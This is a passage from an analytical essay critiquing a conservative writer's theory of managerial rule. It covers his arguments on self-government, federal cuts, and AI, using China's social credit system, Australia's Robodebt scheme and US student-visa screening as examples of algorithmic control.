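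Wilson's distinction is also a sensible answer to Lyons. Voters can decide that they want clean drinking water without voting on how much lead a litre may contain. But some technical questions are also political. A lower limit for lead means higher water bills, and a chemist has no special authority to decide how much of other people's money to spend. Lyons has good reason to complain that officials settle such questions and call the answer science.

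However, "spontaneous order" is the wrong name for what voters do. A market price emerges without anyone choosing it, but a law that passes by 51 votes to 49 is an order from the majority to everyone else, and somebody has to administer it. Managers have not made elections predictable, either. Lyons describes Western countries as "managed democracies" whose leaders control political outcomes, yet Americans twice elected the candidate those leaders most wanted to stop.

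### Tocqueville, Jünger and the habit of self-government

Lyons takes his third argument from Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who wrote *Democracy in America*. Tocqueville feared a new kind of despotism, which he called "administrative despotism for lack of anything better". He described its power as "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would look after people's pleasures and security without terrorising them, and keep them in "perpetual childhood".

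Lyons thinks people lose the ability to govern themselves when managers take over the functions of the churches, guilds and families that compete with them for loyalty, from insurance against misfortune to the search for personal fulfilment. A parish that supported its own widows had to raise money, judge who needed it and settle quarrels over both. Once a welfare office does the job, the widows may get more money, more reliably, but the parishioners no longer practise making such decisions together.

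This is the most interesting of the three arguments, because pointing to elections and courts doesn't answer it, but it is also the one for which Lyons offers the least evidence. He doesn't show that associations decline where administration grows, or that management came first. A welfare office may have opened because the parish was already failing its widows. One of his own favourite examples, the Hindu nationalist volunteer organisation RSS, is evidence against the argument. It grew to at least six million members in India, in what Lyons describes as a state dominated by an entrenched socialist power structure.

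Lyons draws on Ernst Jünger, a German writer and veteran of the First World War, to explain why people accept expert rule. Jünger saw totalitarianism arise between the extremes of a state that wants "perfect security" and an individual in "an equally perfect state of insecurity". Lyons describes how these extremes reinforce each other. When a government names a danger, frightened people let experts make more of their decisions, which leaves them feeling more helpless and easier to frighten the next time.

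Lyons calls Jünger an anti-Nazi philosopher, and Jünger did keep his distance from Hitler's regime. But in the 1920s he had been a militant nationalist who despised the Weimar Republic, which makes him an odd guide to saving a democracy. His account of fear fits populist politicians as well as it fits managers, since a leader who warns of invasion by migrants is also asking frightened people for more power.

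### Liberal or postliberal?

Lyons accepts Nathan Pinkoski's history of how governments came to use banks against their enemies, but the two disagree about whether to call the result liberal. Lyons quotes Pinkoski as saying that liberalism's "cornerstone commitment" is to a real distinction between society and the state. In Pinkoski's view, that distinction is gone when governments get private banks to cut off their opponents, so the present order is postliberal.

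Lyons argues that liberalism was always about liberation, which is "right there in the name". To free individuals from inherited ties, liberalism has to break up the communities that impose them, and only a powerful state can do that. Lyons therefore calls the blurring of public and private liberalism's "inevitable outcome" and thinks it is now at its height in the West.

The choice of word affects the remedy. If Pinkoski is right, people could rebuild the old boundary, for example by forbidding officials to pressure banks, but if Lyons is right, the boundary would fail again and the West needs a civilisation founded on something else. But the origin of a name is weak evidence about a political tradition, and many liberals wrote constitutions and bills of rights to keep governments out of private life. Lyons himself relies on their standards when he objects to arrests for speech, frozen bank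 accounts and cancelled elections, which are violations of liberal rights. By February 2025 he was using Pinkoski's word for the opposite purpose, welcoming Trump's new world as "distinctly post-liberal".

### From parallel institutions to spiritual renewal

In Brussels, Lyons told conservatives that "voting harder" would not save them. He wanted them to build a parallel state from the ground up, with schools, charities, media and mutual aid that would win people's loyalty by helping them. Such a network would be hard to suppress, and each success would help it achieve a larger one. As examples, he cited the RSS, whose volunteers helped bring the BJP to power in India; the Civic Circles through which Hungary's Fidesz party organised childcare, litter collection and local debate; and the Czech dissidents who ran underground universities under Communism.

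This remedy suits his third argument, since people who run a school together get practice in governing themselves. But Lyons also wants "a determined and organized vanguard" to help from above, and he praises Fidesz for going on to conquer the old regime's institutions, at which point the network has become a way to gain state power.

Lyons had more hope for the state after Trump's re-election. In his December 2024 essay *The Counter-Revolution Begins*, he called the victory an opening that might not return for decades, and within months he had taken a government post. The political theorist Patrick Deneen changed his views in a similar way. According to *Caesar Wept*, in the London Review of Books, Deneen once advised conservatives to retreat into small communities and later called for a "better aristocracy" to replace the liberal one.

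In Ottawa, Lyons put politics second to a "deeper war" against people's own timidity, which he blames on the loss of religious faith and of any ambition for glory. He thinks people must recover their souls before they can recover their liberty. Nobody can legislate for that, and Lyons doesn't suggest that anyone should. Putting politics second follows from his view that self-government is a habit, which a president can't confer by decree.

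### Did the federal cuts return decisions to citizens?

Trump's second term is a test of presidential control over the bureaucracy. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk ran for its first four months, set out to shrink the bureaucracy that Lyons wanted to break. In *America Needs A Smarter Government, Not Just A Smaller One*, Zanini and Hamel (2025) estimated the planned spending cuts at $160 billion over the following year but thought the real savings were probably much lower. Lyons conceded in a June 2025 New York Times essay that the campaign had met with "limited success amid stiff resistance".

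Even complete success would not settle who makes decisions afterwards. New England fishing workers had hoped that Trump would give working-class people more of a say, according to Current Affairs' *Make Bureaucracy Great Again*. Instead, DOGE gutted the agency that supplies the weather and fisheries data they depend on, and they gained no new power over fishing policy.

Elsewhere, power moved upwards. Reader Supported News' *How Donald Trump Is Expanding His Authority While Shrinking the Government* describes the administration pushing to slash regulations across government on the same day that Trump threatened Harvard's tax-exempt status unless the university did what he wanted. Some of the changes also helped Musk, who was unelected. The National Labor Relations Board had 24 open investigations into his companies when Trump fired one of its members, which left it unable to rule, according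 to the National Catholic Reporter's *Elon Musk's business models are antithetical to good governance*. Some on the right also had doubts. Chronicles' *The New Social Revolution* says it is hard to tell whether the system of the managerial elites was being "kneecapped—or upgraded".

Lyons could reply that Trump had to break the bureaucracy's grip before anyone could hand power back, and that voters can at least replace a president. Being able to replace a ruler is a real advantage over rule by permanent officials. But Lyons's own history gives him reason to worry, because he credits Franklin Roosevelt, the last president he thinks acted this boldly, with founding the modern managerial state. Tocqueville also doubted that elections would free citizens from an administrative despotism, writing that they leave their dependence just long enough to choose their masters and then return to it.

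To return decisions to citizens, a government would have to give specific powers to those who can use them, such as town councils, state legislatures or the fishermen themselves. Under presidential control alone, the fishermen get one vote every four years, which they must also use to express their views on wars, taxes and immigration.

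## How does Lyons think algorithms and AI extend managerial rule?

Lyons thinks managers want people to be predictable and that software brings them closer to that goal. In his Ottawa speech of May 2025, he called AI "the ultimate manager". He has written very little else about AI, so a reader has to piece the argument together from that speech and from essays on other subjects.

### From data to the "ultimate manager"

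Lyons argues that managers fear whatever they can't control. In The Upheaval's transcript, he describes human beings as "inscrutable, willful, unpredictable, unsafe, unmanageable". Data helps managers because they can rearrange a dataset without resistance from the people in it, but the people themselves stay as messy as before. Lyons therefore expects managers to move on from politics to human nature and try to "automate" man, removing as much chance as possible from his behaviour. He mentions social credit systems and "nudge units", government teams that use psychology to influence people's choices.

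Lyons mentioned AI only once, near the end. He said that some of "our elites" speak openly of replacing self-government with rule by AI, "a cold, all-knowing calculator" that appears to have no bias or emotion, and then of replacing man altogether. He didn't name them, and he left unstated why managerial rule would lead to rule by AI. If managers claim authority because they are more rational than the public, the same reasoning would give more authority to a machine that seems more rational than they are.

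In his 2023 UnHerd extract, Lyons made the simpler argument that automated control is likely to grow because it is easy. An Amazon customer lost the use of his "smart home" after a delivery driver claimed to have heard a racist remark from his doorbell. Lyons asked why Amazon would bother and answered: "Because they can; and so, under a managerial regime, they must." Ease does matter, since officials will use a punishment more often if it takes a second than if it takes a week. But "must" is too strong, because companies lose customers by punishing them. Amazon restored the man's account within about a week.

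### What Lyons takes from Lewis and Strauss

Lyons's fears about controlling human nature come largely from C.S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer. He discussed Lewis in his 2022 essay "A Prophecy of Evil: Tolkien, Lewis, and Technocratic Nihilism", which First Things called "arresting". Rod Dreher quoted it at length in *Against The N.I.C.E. Conditioners*, published in The American Conservative.

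Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1943) starts from a school textbook whose authors claimed that a man who calls a waterfall sublime is only describing his own feelings. Lewis thought pupils would learn from this that nothing is good or bad in itself. If that is true, human nature deserves no special respect, and scientists may reshape it as they would iron. Lewis argued that if mankind ever gained the power to remake itself, a few people would in practice be shaping everyone else to suit themselves, and he called those few the Conditioners. Having explained away every moral standard, they would have only their strongest impulses to follow.

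Lyons finds the same type in Sauron, the tyrant of J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, who cannot bear that others are unpredictable and forges magic rings to dominate their wills.

Lyons takes from the political philosopher Leo Strauss the idea that such a tyranny might never end. A ruler who controlled human nature might be able to stop people from wanting to be free, which earlier tyrants could not do. Strauss warned in *On Tyranny* (1948) that modern tyranny threatened to become "perpetual and universal". Lyons quoted the warning in Ottawa and added, "And now here we are." He thus presents what Strauss called a threat as something that has already happened, although the same speech calls on people to escape it.

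Lewis's argument applies well to scoring software, because somebody has to choose what a score rewards. It applies less well to an AI ruler. If people still set the AI's aims, they are the Conditioners and the AI is their tool. If nobody sets them, no men are ruling other men, and Lyons needs a different argument.

### How much has he written on AI?

In the 2022 essay, Lyons suspected that "the great god Artificial Intelligence" probably wasn't arriving soon. AI remained a minor topic in his work after that. The Upheaval's archive lists two dozen titles from the eight months to June 2024 and the nine months to June 2025, and none of them mentions AI. The closest is "Machine Antihumanism and the Inversion of Family Law", a guest essay by Jeff Shafer.

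In his essay "Just Say No to CBDCs", which Naked Capitalism (2022) quoted at length, Lyons warned that central bank digital currencies (CBDCs) could be "the single greatest expansion of totalitarian power in history" unless the law constrained them in advance. A CBDC is electronic money that a central bank issues itself, whereas today's card payments run through private banks. Opponents mainly fear that officials could control how people spend it, according to RUSI's *Down the Rabbit Hole*, a critical article from a British defence think-tank.

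Several governments have since retreated. Canada and Australia shelved their plans for a digital currency for public use, according to Naked Capitalism's *Central Bank Digital Currency (CBDC) Projects Are Foundering in Five-Eye Nations* (2024). In January 2025 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies not to issue one. Attention in the United States has moved to private stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows the dollar. Naked Capitalism still predicted in *Why Governments Insist on CBDCs or Stablecoins* (2026) that most technologically advanced countries would have one or the other by 2030. Private issuers can freeze tokens too, so Lyons could say that the danger has only moved from governments to companies. But the retreat shows that governments do not adopt every tool of control available to them.

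### Control, judgement and replacement

Lyons doesn't distinguish between claims that need different evidence. To show that officials use software to control people, he needs examples of people changing their behaviour because of it, or of officials using it to punish people they couldn't otherwise have found. To show that software replaces officials' judgement, he needs examples of decisions that take effect without anyone considering the case, or of officials approving whatever the software recommends.

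To support the claim that machines will replace humanity, Lyons would need to name people who intend it and show that their machines could do it. Examples from public administration can test the other two claims but cannot settle this one, because a country could automate every benefits office and still have human beings in charge.

### China's social credit system

In the UnHerd extract, Lyons wrote that China's system is meant to give every person, company and organisation a single score. People with high scores would get privileges such as priority for housing. Those with low scores could lose access to the financial system, and their friends' scores might fall too.

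China has no such national score. Stanford SCCEI's research summary *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System* describes several separate systems: blacklists for serious legal violations, a government financial credit report, commercial ratings by technology firms, and city schemes that reward and punish behaviour, which only 19 of about 330 cities have. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from the German think-tank MERICS, called social credit the least digitised of China's high-tech monitoring programmes.

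The blacklists do the most obvious harm. They contain at least ten million people, less than 1% of the population, according to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* Some of these people can't travel by plane or high-speed train, and others may lose subsidies, loans or professional qualifications. This is control on a large scale, but courts and agencies decide who has broken the law, and they use databases mostly to apply the punishment more widely.

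For a long time, people on the lists had little hope of getting off them. It took the central authorities twenty years, until 2019, to seriously encourage "credit repair", which lets people and companies apply for removal. New national rules for companies took effect on 1 April 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Regulatory Update of the Credit Repair Mechanism* (2025). The state magazine Beijing Review reports that the courts' blacklist of defaulters shrank in 2024 for the first time in a decade.

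The evidence better supports Lyons's account of what the system's designers wanted. Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, describes a Communist Party view of society as a machine that an elite class of engineers can observe, predict and optimise. That is almost exactly what Lyons means by managerialism. But Knight also shows that the party was responding to a real collapse of trust. In 2008, for example, contaminated infant formula killed six babies and put 54,000 others in hospital. The system officials built was also a patchwork, because local governments made their own rules and often their own incompatible databases.

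As evidence that algorithmic control works, Lyons says that nobody jaywalks in Chinese cities any more. Cameras recognise offenders' faces, and offenders are then shamed on a billboard and fined through their bank. If he is right, software is controlling behaviour, but the system is more like a speed camera than a score for a person's whole life.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which didn't need AI, is much better evidence that software can replace officials' judgement. The government used it from 2015 to 2019 to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Software compared recipients' reported earnings with their annual income in tax records. If the figures differed and the person didn't supply other proof, the program spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, so the program often calculated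 debts that people didn't owe.

Suppose a woman spent half the year on benefits, earning nothing, and earned A$26,000 from a job in the other half. She reported everything correctly. Averaging her income over the year made it appear that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no job, so the government demanded some of her benefits back.

Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year by hand, and at its height Robodebt sent out about as many notices in a week. The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. A royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report.

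People could appeal to a tribunal, and some won. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The government didn't challenge his decisions in court, where a defeat would have been public, and kept sending notices to everyone else. It conceded only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato took it to the Federal Court.

Lyons could fairly point to the officials who kept the scheme going even though government lawyers had doubted its legality as early as 2014. But elected ministers wanted the savings. Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, took the plan to cabinet. The commission found that he had failed to inform cabinet properly, which he denies. The government needed officials who looked at each file and were secure enough in their jobs to refuse, so making civil servants easier to fire would not have helped.

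### Student visas in the United States

In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, so that it could cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. Later that month, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had cancelled perhaps more than 300 visas. He did not say how many of those students the software had picked out.

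People, rather than AI, seem to have done much of the campaign's work. At a trial in Boston that July, a Homeland Security official testified that analysts had gone through more than 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, an anonymously run website that lists critics of Israel. They wrote reports on up to about 200. The software may have found others.

A student can hardly contest a cancelled visa, because a court can review the decision only if the government then tries to deport the student on that ground alone. In September 2025, Judge William Young in Boston ruled that the government's campaign against pro-Palestinian non-citizens had violated the First Amendment.

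This is the kind of control Lyons fears, because students who think software is reading their posts have a reason to stop posting. Chronicles, a conservative magazine, compares the programme with the surveillance that followed the September 2001 attacks and calls it naive to expect the government to watch only foreigners. But the campaign came from an elected president's appointees, not from a bureaucracy outside their control. Lyons joined the same department about three months after the campaign began.

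### Would AI take the managers' jobs?

In the managerial doom loop, every new manager makes managers as a group more powerful. AI could reverse this, because if software can write reports and check files, an office needs fewer managers, and by Lyons's reasoning the group should lose power. He does not address this possibility in the Ottawa speech, although he mentions both the doom loop and the "ultimate manager" there.

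Lyons could reply that automation creates administrative work as well as reducing it. Australia's Robodebt scheme spared officials from checking files, but it later created work for lawyers, a royal commission and the staff who arranged refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims another A$475 million.

Or senior managers may prefer software to colleagues. A computer program will never compete with them for promotion, unlike the rival whom Parkinson's civil servant feared. But then senior managers gain by dismissing those below them, so managers no longer have the common interest that Lyons says makes them a class. Counting administrators, including contractors, before and after an agency automates would show which reply is better.

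### Enemies of bureaucracy who build AI

Some of the bureaucracy's loudest enemies build or finance AI, and Lyons addressed this a year before Elon Musk began cutting the federal workforce. In *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives*, Lyons (2024) examined the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", in which the technology investor Marc Andreessen lists bureaucracy among his enemies and calls AI a "universal problem solver". Andreessen also writes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and he describes deaths that AI could have prevented as a form of murder.

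Lyons argues that Andreessen and Musk are right-wing because they accept hierarchy, but progressives because they expect technology to make the future better than the past. Conservatives object to "woke" ideas as an attack on the family and the moral order, while these men object to them mainly as an obstacle to progress. Lyons also thinks many of them rank people by intelligence, and he argues that anyone who does so would have to defer to a more intelligent AI as a superior being.

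This is his most developed argument about AI, but it doesn't quite work. A person can value intelligence without believing that the most intelligent people should rule. The passages Lyons quotes from Andreessen also praise technology for liberating "human potential".

Still, Lyons expected conservatives and technologists to clash once they had mostly beaten their common enemy, and he thought the technologists would start with the advantage. For the time being, he advised against "breaking up with friends and allies". Farrell, in *The Reactionary Right is Not a Monolith*, describes a similar split between a faction that wants cultural stability and one that wants to accelerate change. He adds that earlier conservative coalitions held together for decades despite such tensions.

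The advice to wait is risky if the technologists can use a victory to build the system that Lyons fears. Andreessen's faith in technical solutions and limitless progress is already close to managerialism, judged by Lyons's own list of managerial beliefs. In Ottawa, Lyons attacked elites who want AI to rule and praised Americans for leading the revolt against managers, but he did not mention that some of AI's promoters had joined the revolt.

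Chronicles argues that the managers' power may be growing. It notes that the Trump administration decided to put the foreign aid agency USAID under the State Department instead of ending its work, which could make it less transparent. Musk's company SpaceX also has a contract to build a network of hundreds of spy satellites for an American intelligence agency. SpaceX won that contract before Trump's return, so it is better evidence that surveillance survives a change of president than that Trump expanded it.

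It is also unclear whether managers gain from AI. Musk both controls and runs his companies, much as Burnham's early capitalists did. If AI lets people like him run large organisations with fewer managers, power could move back to owners, who hardly appear in Lyons's theory.
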